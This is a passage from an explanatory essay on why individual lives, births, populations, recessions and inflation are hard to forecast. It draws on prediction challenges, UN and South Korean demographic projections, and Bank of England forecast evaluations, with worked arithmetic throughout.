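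Yan and Rahal have weaker evidence for their suggestion that new kinds of data are beginning to allow high accuracy. A model trained on Danish work and health records predicted deaths with about 78 per cent accuracy, which beat simpler models but still left many errors. A Dutch challenge on births has since compared detailed surveys with records for a whole population.

Better measurement at age nine can also improve forecasts only to a limited extent. Some later events have early signs, such as a parent's failing health, but many do not. Yan and Rahal accept that forecasts get harder as they reach further ahead. For example, it is harder to predict how someone will vote three elections from now than at the next one. The ceiling for a six-year forecast of a child's grades is therefore almost certainly well below 1, though its exact value is unknown. Welfare agencies often need to look only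 weeks or months ahead, so their forecasts may do better than the Challenge's. But they must also apply what they learned from past families to new ones, and circumstances may have changed in the meantime.

### Understanding without prediction

Salganik and colleagues were troubled that data used in 750 papers had produced such poor predictions. One response is that social scientists understand much less about childhood than they thought. Another is that prediction is a bad test of understanding, because researchers can learn what causes an outcome, or describe how groups differ, without being able to predict any one person's life. A third is that existing theories are right but incomplete, and should be extended to explain why lives are hard to predict, as Lorenz's work does for weather.

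The second response is correct at least in part. Suppose that a school district offers tutoring to half of 2,121 children, chosen by lot, and that it raises their average grade by 0.2 points. Suppose also that grades typically differ from the average by 0.7 points. The random error in comparing the two halves is about 0.03 points, so researchers could be very confident that tutoring works. But the tutoring accounts for only

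(0.2² ÷ 4) ÷ 0.7² ≈ 0.02

of the variation in grades. A model that knew exactly which children had received tutoring, and exactly how much it helped, would have an R² of 0.02. Dozens of such findings could all be true and still leave most of the differences between children unexplained.

A low R² is compatible with good knowledge of causes, but a wrong theory would also produce one, and the Challenge could not distinguish the two cases. An experiment such as the one with tutoring could distinguish them. The district could use the experiment's result to decide whether to pay for tutors, but not to identify the children whose grades are about to fall. An agency that wants to identify those children has to show that its model works on new families, and Salganik and colleagues advise it to check first whether a model with a few variables would do just as well.

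## Births and populations

At the end of 2020 about 5.9 million people aged 18 to 45 lived in the Netherlands, and roughly 15 per cent of them had a child over the next three years. A forecaster could have tried to predict which of them would have a child, or only how many would. Forecasts of individual births are mediocre even with excellent data, whereas forecasts of whole populations are often good for a decade or two.

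### Who will have a child?

Salganik and Cantrell, who had both worked on the Fragile Families predictions, took part in a similar challenge on births. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report how 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents would have a child, by birth or adoption, between 2021 and 2023. Births suit such a test because they can be measured with little error, unlike one term's grades.

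The researchers had two sources. One was a long-running survey about health, relationships and values, which also asks people whether they want children. Many respondents had dropped out, so the organisers knew the outcome for only 1,382 of them. The other was the Dutch government's registers of families, incomes, jobs and homes, which cover everyone. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), the paper that introduced the challenge, calls the survey "wide" and the registers "long". The registers include far more people but don't record what they want.

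Accuracy in the ordinary sense would be a poor score here. Someone who predicted that nobody would have a child would be right about 85 per cent of the register population and would find none of the parents. The organisers used F1, which combines recall, the share of actual new parents whom the model found, with precision, the share of predicted new parents who did have a child:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

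F1 is 1 for a perfect forecast and falls towards 0 if either share does.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases with known outcomes | 987 | about 4 million |
| People who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Both winning models used sets of decision trees, an established method in which each tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions and the model adds up the results. Two teams tried newer methods on the registers. One trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, on people's lives represented as sequences of events. The other further trained a large language model on the life histories written out as text. Both newer models scored 0.57.

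A simple model that used only age, sex, existing children, partnership and education had an F1 score of 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the registers, about a third of the best scores. This gap overstates the advantage of the best models, because the simple model predicted a child only when the estimated probability was above one half, while several teams had tuned their cut-offs to raise F1. Predicting a child for everyone in the register data would have given a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 2 × 0.15 × 1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.26, higher than the simple model's 0.19.

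A better benchmark is a model that uses only whether respondents said they wanted a child, and how soon. It scored 0.64, and only 38 per cent of the survey entries beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed the answers about intentions and retrained two of the strongest models, both did much worse, even though hundreds of other answers remained in the data.

The two best scores are not directly comparable, because F1 tends to be higher when the event is more common. After the organisers adjusted the survey data to match the registers' rate of 15 per cent, the survey model scored 0.63, with a margin of error that included 0.59. But on the same group of people, the register model made slightly larger errors. So a model trained on fewer than a thousand people who had been asked about their plans did at least as well as one trained on the records of four million. Adding the register model's predictions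 to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68, so the records contained useful information that the survey data lacked.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, nobody could tell whether the teams had failed because they had data on too few children. Here the organisers could check by training models on samples of increasing size. The best register model improved little beyond about 100,000 people, and the survey model improved little beyond about 1,000. Combining the top models did not help either. A shortage of cases is therefore unlikely to explain these models' errors, though a model with richer facts about each person might still need more people to learn from.

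### The luck of conception

Researchers could not estimate a ceiling on how accurately children's grades can be predicted, but medical knowledge makes it possible to estimate one for births. Doctors know roughly how likely a couple is to conceive in a given month and how often a pregnancy ends in miscarriage. Sivak and colleagues used such figures to simulate a population in which luck was the only thing a forecaster didn't know.

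The researchers gave each simulated woman the age, partnership status and intentions of a real woman in the survey. Those who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried every month. The program randomly drew each woman's monthly chance of conceiving and the age at which she would become sterile from the ranges found in medical studies, then drew the month of any conception and whether the pregnancy lasted. Women without a partner did not have children, and women who had a partner but didn't want a child had one only if contraception failed. The researchers then fitted a model using age, partnership status and intentions, and scored it on other simulated women. Its remaining errors came from chance alone.

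Most of the monthly luck in conceiving evens out over three years, so in this respect it is easier to forecast whether a woman will have a child within three years than within one, whereas longer weather forecasts are harder. A woman who starts trying in January 2021 must conceive within about 27 months to have a child by the end of 2023. If her chance is 20 per cent a month, she will almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.8²⁷ = 99.8 per cent, leaving miscarriage aside). If it is 5 per cent a month, she has a 75 per cent chance. To have a child by the end of 2021, she must conceive within about three months, and the two chances fall to 49 and 14 per cent.

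Contraceptive failure was harder to simulate because the team had no good figures for it. About 17 per cent of Dutch births are unplanned, but some of those result from not using contraception, which a forecaster might partly predict. The highest possible F1 is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers if failures cause only 1 per cent of births, and 0.86 and 0.88 if they cause all 17 per cent.

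Sivak and colleagues think the true ceiling for forecasts from the survey is probably lower than this one. Their simulated forecaster knows intentions that are definite, shared by both partners and unchanging, but real people answer "maybe", separate, lose a job or change their minds. Of 337 women in the survey who had a partner and expected no more children, 12 had a child within three years. The simulation also leaves out chance in health, work and meeting a partner. Some of what it treats as luck, such as differences in fertility between women of the same age, may depend on measurable genes or health, which would raise the ceiling, but Sivak and colleagues think the omitted sources of chance matter more.

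To reach the simulated ceiling, the best survey model would have to raise its recall from 66 per cent to between 83 and 99 per cent without losing precision. Over all its rounds, the challenge had raised it by 8 points. Some of the gap comes from missing information, because the organisers left out medical records, which are too sensitive to share, and had no genetic data. Some comes from chance that the simulation ignored. The rest would be learning error, which is probably small for the methods the teams tried because their learning curves were flat. The survey gap is also uncertain because the test group had only 395 people. The margin of error on the best score runs from 0.68 to 0.83 and overlaps the margin on the lowest survey ceiling, which starts at 0.81.

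As in the Fragile Families Challenge, the task was easier than a true forecast, because the models learned from other people's outcomes for the same years. If the pandemic changed how many people had children, the models could learn this from the training data, whereas someone forecasting next year's births has no outcomes from that year to learn from.

### The people who are already born

Everyone who will be 30 in twenty years is 10 today, so a school census is already a fairly good count of them. A few will die and others will move in or out of the country, but changes in how many children people want won't affect their number. Demographers use this fact in the cohort-component method, which The Korea Times (2025) describes as projecting fertility, mortality and migration separately.

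In an imaginary country with no migration, women have all their children between 20 and 39 and nobody lives past 80. To project the population twenty years ahead, a forecaster moves each age group into the next one, multiplies it by the share who survive, here 99, 97 and 80 per cent, and adds the children born. The number of women of childbearing age falls from 150,000 to 99,000 over the twenty years, an average of about 125,000. A rate of 1.2 children per woman gives about 150,000 people under 20 at the end of the period, and a rate of 0.8 gives about 100,000.

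| Age | Today | In 20 years, at 1.2 children per woman | In 20 years, at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| 20–39 | 300,000 | 198,000 | 198,000 |
| 40–59 | 280,000 | 291,000 | 291,000 |
| 60–79 | 200,000 | 224,000 | 224,000 |
| Total | 980,000 | 863,000 | 813,000 |

A forecaster who expected a rate of 1.2 when the true rate was 0.8 would predict 50 per cent more children than were born, but would overestimate the total population by only about 6 per cent. The error affects only people born after the projection was made. The error then grows, because the extra children in the forecast are also expected to have children. After another twenty years at the same two rates, the forecast total is about 16 per cent too high.

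Real projections use single years of age and separate rates for men and women, but the principle is the same. The arithmetic of who survives and grows older correctly describes how a population changes, and nearly all the uncertainty is in the rates that go into it.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The birth rate is uncertain for two different reasons. Suppose that each of n people has a probability p of having a child in the next three years, and that their luck is independent. The share who do will typically differ from p by

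√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

so the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people. Now suppose that something moves everyone's probability at once, such as a recession or a change in what people think of parenthood. That shift passes straight into the total, however many people there are. If its typical size is s, the two kinds of error combine to

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n + s²)

With p at 15 per cent and a typical shared shift of one percentage point, the errors are:

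| People | Independent chance only | With the shared shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.36 points | 1.06 points |
| 1 million | 0.04 points | 1.00 points |

A shift in everyone's chance of having a child matters little compared with individual luck in a group of a hundred people, but far more than luck in a group of a million. Among the 5.9 million Dutch residents in the challenge, independent luck would typically change the number of new parents by about 900 out of 880,000. Because couples have their children together, the real figure is nearer 1,200, or about 0.14 per cent. A fall in everyone's chance from 15 to 14 per cent would reduce the number of new parents by 59,000.

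Because a national forecast covers so many people, the luck that limits forecasts about individuals averages out, but changes that people go through together do not.

### The United Nations' record

The United Nations has published world population projections since the 1950s. The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared those made from 1958 onwards with the UN's later estimate for the year 2000, which was 6.06 billion. The projections missed by 2.8 per cent on average. The 1958 projection was 3.6 per cent too high, and the worst, from 1968, was 7 per cent too high. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) extended the comparison to 2020 and found that most projections were within 1 or 2 per cent.

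Projections for single countries were much worse, off by 4.8 per cent on average after five years and by 17 per cent after thirty. Some of these errors cancel in the world total, and migration errors cancel completely, because anyone who leaves one country arrives in another. For a single country, migration matters about as much as fertility, and the National Research Council found that forecasters had predicted even its direction correctly only 60 per cent of the time.

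However, all of the projections for 2000 were too high. If the errors for individual countries had been independent, some of the totals should have been too low. A major reason for the overestimates was that fertility fell faster than forecasters expected in several countries at once during the 1990s.

The errors were concentrated among young children and the very old, as the cohort method would lead one to expect. For people aged about 15 to 64, projections for the world's major regions were within 2 per cent. Fifteen-year projections for Europe and Northern America had 12 per cent too many children under five. They also had 12 per cent too few people over eighty, because death rates at those ages fell faster than forecasters expected.

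Population forecasts also start from inexact counts. The errors in these counts averaged about 3 per cent, though a 1991 census in Nigeria cut estimates of its population by almost 30 per cent. They explained at least 60 per cent of the bias in five-year projections but only about 10 per cent in thirty-year ones. An error in the starting count stays roughly in proportion to the population, whereas an error in a weather map grows. Over time, errors in the birth, death and migration rates accumulate and exceed the error in the count.

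A small percentage error in a population forecast doesn't necessarily imply much skill, because the size of a population changes slowly. Keilman (1998) reviewed studies of earlier forecasts for industrialised countries and concluded that the forecasts had been informative for perhaps 10 to 15 years ahead. More sophisticated methods had brought little improvement.

### South Korea

The fall in South Korea's birth rate shows how large a shared shift can be. The country's total fertility rate fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if the current year's birth rates for each age applied throughout her life. Where few people die young, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without migration.

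Asia Economy's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries* looks back at a projection for 2010 to 2060 by Statistics Korea, the national statistical office. The projection put the 2022 fertility rate at 1.37 and births at 450,000. The actual figures were 0.78 and about 249,000. If 450,000 had been the right expectation, independent chance variation among couples would typically have moved the total by about 670. The actual shortfall was about 201,000, or 300 times as large.

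Almost all of the error in projected births came from the fertility rate. The true rate was 57 per cent of the projected one, and the true number of births was 55 per cent of the projected number, so the projection must have been within a few per cent on the number of potential mothers, all of whom were already alive in 2010. The same projection put the share of people over 65 in 2022 at 17.2 per cent, and the actual share was 17.4 per cent.

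Korean forecasters then made a series of misses that changed direction:

| Forecast | Expected fertility rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics Korea, 2016 | a rise in 2017, from 1.18 | 1.05 in 2017 |
| Statistics Korea, 2019 | lowest in 2021, at 0.86 | 0.81 in 2021, then lower |
| Statistics Korea, 2021 | lowest in 2024, at 0.70 | lowest in 2023, at 0.72 |
| National Assembly Budget Office, 2022 | 0.69 in 2026 | 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026 |
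| Statistics Korea, 2023 | 0.65 in 2025 | 0.80 in 2025 |
| U.S. Census Bureau, 2024 | 0.68 in 2024 and constant afterwards | 0.75 in 2024, 0.80 in 2025 |

Asia Economy's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'* describes the first two and reports that parliament's Budget Office criticised Statistics Korea for predicting a rebound every time. Kwon, in *Baby Crying Stops in Korea*, reports the Budget Office's much more pessimistic forecast. Statistics Korea's 2021 projection was the best of the six because it got the low point almost right and predicted a recovery afterwards. But the rate kept falling, and in December 2023 Statistics Korea replaced that projection with a more pessimistic one, according to The Japan Times (2023). Births began to rise in April 2024.

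The U.S. Census Bureau stopped forecasting a recovery in fertility even later. *Census Bureau Releases Updated Population Estimates and Projections for 34 Countries* (November 2024) explains that earlier projections had assumed a gradual rise "based on stationary-population theories", but that the Bureau had seen no evidence of one. The Bureau instead held the rate constant as a compromise between further decline and recovery.

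Lee (2026), in *Demographic Decomposition of the Recent Rebound in Live Births and Its Implications*, attributes the extra 16,000 births in 2025 mainly to higher birth rates among women in their thirties, which added about 13,800. A larger generation of women reaching their early thirties added about 2,300, an effect that any cohort projection would have shown decades ahead. The higher birth rates partly reflect weddings that couples had postponed during the pandemic. Postponement makes the fertility rate misleading because the rate falls while people wait and rises when they catch up, even if they end up with the same number of children. Lee thinks it is too early to say whether the rise will last.

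In South Korea, marriages affect births about two years later, which helps a forecaster with the next couple of years but not with the next twenty. Marriage figures can also mislead. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports that births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, while marriages in September fell by 11.7 per cent. The ministry says many couples delayed registering because of a national holiday and because the government had announced payments to newlyweds from 2027. Thousands of couples delayed for the same reasons, so their decisions did not cancel out.

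Both limits contributed to the errors in the Korean forecasts. The pandemic was a later shock that no theory of childbearing would have included in 2016. But the repeated forecasts of a rebound also relied on a theory that predicted low fertility would correct itself but did not predict when. The National Research Council described two opinions about such errors. One is that people's choices about marriage and children are inherently unpredictable, and the other is that better theory could eventually remove part of the error. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, but demographers who can explain each turn well afterwards still miss the next one, so they clearly lack something besides data.

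Sivak and colleagues propose rerunning their challenge on later years as the registers grow. That would show whether the signs that identified new parents in 2021 to 2023 still work. If they don't, there could have been a structural break in people's behaviour.

### When will the world's population peak?

The UN has lowered its long-range population forecasts considerably in a few years. Its 2019 revision projected that the world's population would still be growing in 2100, at 10.9 billion. The 2022 revision projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the chance of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. The UN now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier, a reduction of 6 per cent.

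A new paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick puts the peak in world population in 2056, three decades before the UN's date, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

Small differences in the assumed fertility rate are enough to produce disagreements of this kind. The UN publishes high and low variants whose fertility rates eventually lie half a child per woman above and below its main projection (Our World in Data, 2024). Where the main projection is 2.1 children per woman, the low variant is 1.6, which gives about 24 per cent fewer births after one generation and about 56 per cent fewer after three. A forecaster in 2026 knows fairly well how many 50-year-olds there will be in 2056, because they are already 20, but most people under 50 in 2100 will have parents who have not been born yet.

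## Recessions and inflation

Korean demographers projected the number of older people almost exactly but repeatedly failed to predict turns in the birth rate. Economists' forecasts have a similar record. They are fairly accurate while an economy grows at its usual pace and least accurate when growth stops.

### 153 recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They used forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the average of the private forecasts that Consensus Economics collects every month. They counted a recession whenever a country's GDP fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12 per cent.

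| Date of the private forecasts | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

The IMF did about as badly. It had forecast six of the recessions by April of the year before, and by October of the recession year it still had not forecast 40 of them. According to BNN Bloomberg (2019), Andrew Brigden, an economist at a private forecasting firm, found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

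Forecasts of the American recession after the 2008 crisis were typical. In January 2008 private forecasters expected the economy to grow by about 3 per cent in 2009. They lowered that figure month by month until, by the end of 2009, it matched the actual fall of about 3 per cent. After missing the crisis, forecasters became too pessimistic. In September 2009 they predicted recessions in eight countries for 2010, but only three of those happened, according to a column on VoxEU. Forecasters then largely failed to predict the next round of recessions, in 2011 and 2012.

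Counting missed recessions is a harsh way to score a forecast. Suppose the economy will either grow by 3 per cent or shrink by 2, and the forecaster publishes the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities. If the probability of a recession is p, the forecast is

3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p

Expected growth falls below zero only when the probability of a recession is more than 60 per cent. A forecaster who correctly put the chance of a recession at one in three would publish a growth forecast of 1.3 per cent and, if the recession came, be judged to have missed it. But this excuses little of the forecasters' record. In the April before a recession, their average forecast was close to the one for any other year, so they had barely raised their estimate of the odds.

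Fear of announcing bad news doesn't seem to be the main reason either, because forecasters also underestimate booms. An and colleagues found that forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low in December of the boom year.

### How far ahead forecasts have skill

In 2021 the economists Jörg Breitung and Malte Knüppel compared forecasts from Consensus Economics with the weakest benchmark, the average value of the variable being forecast. They concluded that forecasts of the main economic variables were barely informative beyond two to four quarters ahead.

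The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) fits this finding. It compares the Bank's forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with those of an autoregression, a formula that predicts a variable from its own recent values and whose predictions gradually return to the variable's long-run average. One year ahead, the formula's typical error was 20 per cent larger than the Bank's for inflation (the yearly rise in consumer prices) and 30 per cent larger for growth. Two and three years ahead, the errors were the same size, so the Bank's economists and their large model had no advantage over the formula.

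In calm years, the errors also stop growing as forecasts look further ahead. From 2015 to 2019 the Bank's typical inflation error was 0.6 points one and two years ahead and 0.5 points three years ahead. So even one year ahead, the Bank's forecasters had no useful information specific to the year they were forecasting. They knew only that inflation would probably be near the Bank's 2 per cent target, which was correct until 2021.

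### The surge of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the Bank forecast that British inflation would peak at 4.0 per cent at the end of that year and then fall back towards 2. It reached 10.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2022, which was 8.2 points above the forecast. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, to review its methods. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, set its errors beside those of five other central banks and of outside forecasters:

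| Typical error of inflation forecasts one year ahead, in points | 2015–2019 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Outside forecasters of British inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

The outside forecasters' errors closely tracked the Bank's, with a correlation of 0.97. Bernanke took this as support for the view that worldwide shocks caused most of the error, including the pandemic, broken supply chains and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. But economists trained in the same theory could also share the same mistake. Bernanke allowed for this, writing that any deficiencies of method belonged to central banks in general. The Fragile Families Challenge raised the same question, because all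 the teams predicted poorly for the same children.

*Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks, and the Bank's 2026 evaluation found no rival that beat them consistently over the decade. This shows how hard the inflation surge was to forecast with existing methods.

### Later shocks and the hindsight test

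A central bank's forecast is conditional on assumptions about things its model doesn't explain. The Bank of England takes the future prices of oil and gas, the exchange rate and its own interest rate largely from financial markets, and tax and spending plans from the government. If gas prices later quadruple, the forecast will be wrong even if the model is right.

Economists can measure this by running the forecast again after the event with the true values of the inputs. It splits the error in two:

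outcome − forecast = [outcome − rerun with true inputs] + [rerun with true inputs − forecast]

The second bracket is the share that news about the inputs explains. The first bracket contains everything else, such as a faulty model, bad judgement, a wrong estimate of the starting state and shocks that the inputs don't capture.

In its August 2021 forecast, the Bank assumed a gas price for the third quarter of 2022 that was 77 per cent below the actual price. When its staff put the actual energy prices into their model, about 4 of the 8.2 points of error disappeared. Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic (2025), in *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model*, ran a similar test on the ECB's forecasts, which were 8 points too low by the end of 2022. Unexpected energy and food prices accounted for about 70 per cent of that error.

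The Bank attributes most of its other 4 points to global factors too, chiefly the prices of goods that Britain imports. Under the Bank's standard assumptions, the unexpected rise in world export prices explains just under 1 point. The staff attribute a further 2 points to firms passing the higher costs on to customers faster and more fully than the models assumed. The price rise was a shock, but those 2 points reflect a failure of structural understanding, because the models were wrong about how firms pass on costs.

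Some of the first 4 points may belong there as well. The staff reran the forecast on a version of their model that they had improved using what the surge taught them about energy. The result is the forecast someone would have made in 2021 with perfect knowledge of gas prices and a model from 2025. A forecaster with the same gas prices but only the model of the time might have recovered less.

An input can also be wrong in a way that forecasters could have foreseen. In February 2021 the Bank assumed, by convention, that the government would let its furlough scheme expire, because ministers had not yet announced an extension. Nearly everyone expected an extension, which came soon afterwards, and the unemployment forecast was too high. In August 2022 the Bank's central forecast kept energy prices high for years, although futures markets pointed to a fall. The Bank switched to the market's path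 in November, and prices then fell even faster than that path. A hindsight test would count both errors as news about inputs, but the forecasters already had information that would have reduced them.

The test results are very different for the years after the peak. For the forecasts that the Bank made from August 2021 onwards, inflation two years ahead was on average nearly 2 percentage points higher than forecast, and wage growth was nearly 3 points higher. Incorrect inputs explain very little of these errors. For the forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022, using the true inputs makes the errors larger, because energy later became cheaper than the Bank had assumed and inflation was still higher than forecast. Incorrect inputs do explain most of the errors in GDP forecasts two years ahead.

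Unforeseeable shocks therefore account for perhaps half of the peak error in Britain and possibly more in the euro area, but for little of the stubborn inflation that followed. In *An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections*, Chahad, Martínez Hernández and colleagues (2024) found that short-range errors had since shrunk to near their pre-pandemic size, and that unpredictable energy prices, which were now falling, explained a good part of the remaining error.

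### A starting state that keeps changing

Meteorologists know the state of the atmosphere within hours, but economists get their first estimate of a quarter's output some weeks after it ends, and statisticians then revise that estimate for years. In January 2009 the American government estimated that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the last three months of 2008, but it later revised the rate to more than 8 per cent. The committee that dates American recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. Loungani, Stekler and Tamirisa, in *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?*, say that most recessions go undetected until they are well under way.

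The Bank of England measured the effect of data revisions by scoring the same forecasts against both the first published figures and the figures available up to three years later.

| Typical error since August 2021, in points | Against first figures | Against later figures |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, current quarter | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| GDP growth, one year ahead | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Wage growth, current quarter | 0.7 | 1.1 |
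| Wage growth, one year ahead | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Inflation, one year ahead | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Growth is measured over the previous four quarters, so most of the period covered by the "current" figure was already over when the Bank published it. Revisions nearly triple the error in estimates of current growth but hardly matter for forecasts a year ahead, where other errors are much larger.

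Britain's statisticians do not revise consumer price inflation, so bad price data can't have caused the large inflation forecast errors of 2021 and 2022. Other data could still have contributed indirectly. Inflation depends partly on spare capacity, the gap between what an economy produces and what it could produce without straining. Economists can't observe this gap, so they infer it from output, unemployment, wages and prices. In these years the unemployment figures were unusually unreliable, because too few people were answering the official labour survey, and some of the revisions to GDP were unusually large. The Bank now thinks that Britain had less spare capacity after 2021 than it believed at the time. Overestimating spare capacity probably caused part of the inflation error, but the evaluation gives no figure for it.

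### Wrong models

If a forecaster makes full use of the available information, nobody holding the same information can predict the errors that remain. Errors that are predictable are therefore a sign of learning error. The simplest kind to look for is bias, a tendency to miss in one direction, because the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

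From 2015 to 2019, the Bank's forecasts of unemployment two years ahead had a typical error of 0.9 points and were 0.8 points too high on average. This bias made up about four fifths of the squared error (0.64 ÷ 0.81), so subtracting 0.8 from every forecast would have removed most of it. The Bank's evaluators had pointed out the same tendency in 2015. For inflation forecasts over the same period, also two years ahead, the typical error was 0.6 points and the bias was 0.1, about 3 per cent of the squared error.

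These figures are rounded and cover five years, and successive forecasts overlap, so chance could produce some bias. The contrast is still large. In the calm years the Bank misunderstood the labour market, while its inflation errors looked much like noise.

In *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at BoE*, Kanngiesser and Willems (2024) found that when the Bank correctly foresaw a rise in wages, inflation repeatedly came out higher than forecast, so the Bank must have assumed too weak a link from wages to prices. They also found that the Bank's Phillips curve, which describes how inflation rises when unemployment falls, was too flat. Both faults would make forecasts too low in a period like 2022 and 2023, when wages were rising fast and unemployment was very low. The Bank warns that the results of such tests depend a good deal on which years economists include.

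Forecasters may also use a decent model badly. An and colleagues found that downward revisions tended to follow one another month after month. If forecasters took in bad news all at once, the direction of their next revision would be unpredictable. Bernanke found a similar pattern at the Bank of England, where staff made each forecast by changing the previous one slightly. Their manual adjustments could also hide faults in the underlying model. He recommended that the Bank replace its central model, COMPASS, or at least thoroughly rebuild it.

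Better models have not yet improved forecasts much. When the Bank tested its record against three models, only COMPASS, which staff had rebuilt after the surge, did better on inflation two and three years ahead, with errors about a tenth smaller. The similar accuracy of the forecasts could mean that the remaining error is noise, or that all the models share a fault, and there is a good candidate for that fault.

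### When the average moves

Hendry (2003), an Oxford economist, compares an economic model to a road map in *Forecasting Pitfalls*. A bad map can still give good estimates of how long a journey will take. If one road in ten on the map doesn't exist, and this makes every trip about 10 per cent longer than expected, the driver can add 10 per cent. Ptolemy's circles worked for eclipses on the same principle. Forecasts fail when something changes the journey itself, for example when a bridge closes and a trip that used to take an hour now takes three. Hendry calls this a location shift, because the average around which outcomes vary moves to a new level and stays there. Location shifts harm forecasts more than any other kind of structural break.

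Suppose inflation varies around an average of 2 per cent for years, and the average then jumps to 7 per cent. One forecaster always predicts the old average. A second expects inflation to move halfway back to the old average each year, which is closer to how many economic models behave. A third predicts the previous year's figure. Inflation was 2.0 per cent in the year before the table begins.

| Year | Actual inflation | Error of "old average" | Error of "halfway back" | Error of "same as last time" |
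|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| 4 (the shift) | 7.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 |
| 5 | 6.5 | +4.5 | +1.75 | −1.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | +5.0 | +2.75 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 7.5 | +5.5 | +3.0 | +0.5 |

All three miss the shift by the same amount. Afterwards, the first two err in the same direction every year until someone changes the average in their model. The third contains no economics, but its errors are small again after one year. It was the worst of the three in the quiet years because it treats every temporary fluctuation as if it would last.

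Let s be the typical size of the noise and d the size of the shift. After the shift, the average squared error is s² + d² for the old average and 2s² for "same as last time", whose error includes both last year's noise and this year's. "Same as last time" is therefore more accurate whenever the shift is larger than the noise.

Hendry saw this happen in March 2009, while teaching a course at the Bank of Japan. News came that Japanese exports were 40 per cent lower than a year earlier, which nobody there had foreseen. Asked what to expect next month, Hendry said another 40 per cent. This horrified the audience, who expected some return to normal. An article for the Oxford Martin School recounts that the fall deepened before exports recovered. The conventional forecasts were too high throughout the fall and too low throughout the recovery.

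British inflation after 2021 looks like another case. Between 2022 and 2025, inflation averaged 3.9 points above both the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts and those of the simple autoregression. The two methods have almost nothing in common except that both forecast a return to earlier levels of inflation. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that the Bank put too much faith in "anchored expectations", the idea that households and firms would keep expecting low inflation whatever happened to prices. The Bank thinks workers and firms may now set wages and prices differently, but it has only five three-year-ahead forecasts on which to judge this.

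Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that unpredictable shocks caused some of the Bank's forecast errors, but slow reactions caused others. A run of large, growing one-period-ahead errors in the same direction was enough to reveal that the trend had changed. They show that updating the model as soon as such a run appeared would have improved substantially on the Bank's projections. According to INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*, they intend the method to work alongside the Bank's own models.

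A lasting shift is hard to tell from a temporary shock at first. At the end of 2022, the naive rule of "same as last time" would have forecast inflation of 10.8 per cent a year later, but it was about 4.2 per cent. Energy prices had risen and fallen again, and the peak was not a new average. Castle and colleagues' method is more careful than the naive rule, but they developed it with this episode in view. A fair test would be to apply it to the next episode and count its false alarms as well.

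Small shifts in an average are harder to detect than large ones. By the formula used earlier for exposing a faulty theory of gravity, a shift half the size of the noise takes about 16 observations to detect. With quarterly data, that takes four years, and the average may have shifted again by then. Astronomers could detect Mercury's tiny drift only because their observations had so little noise.

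### Noise before, ignorance after

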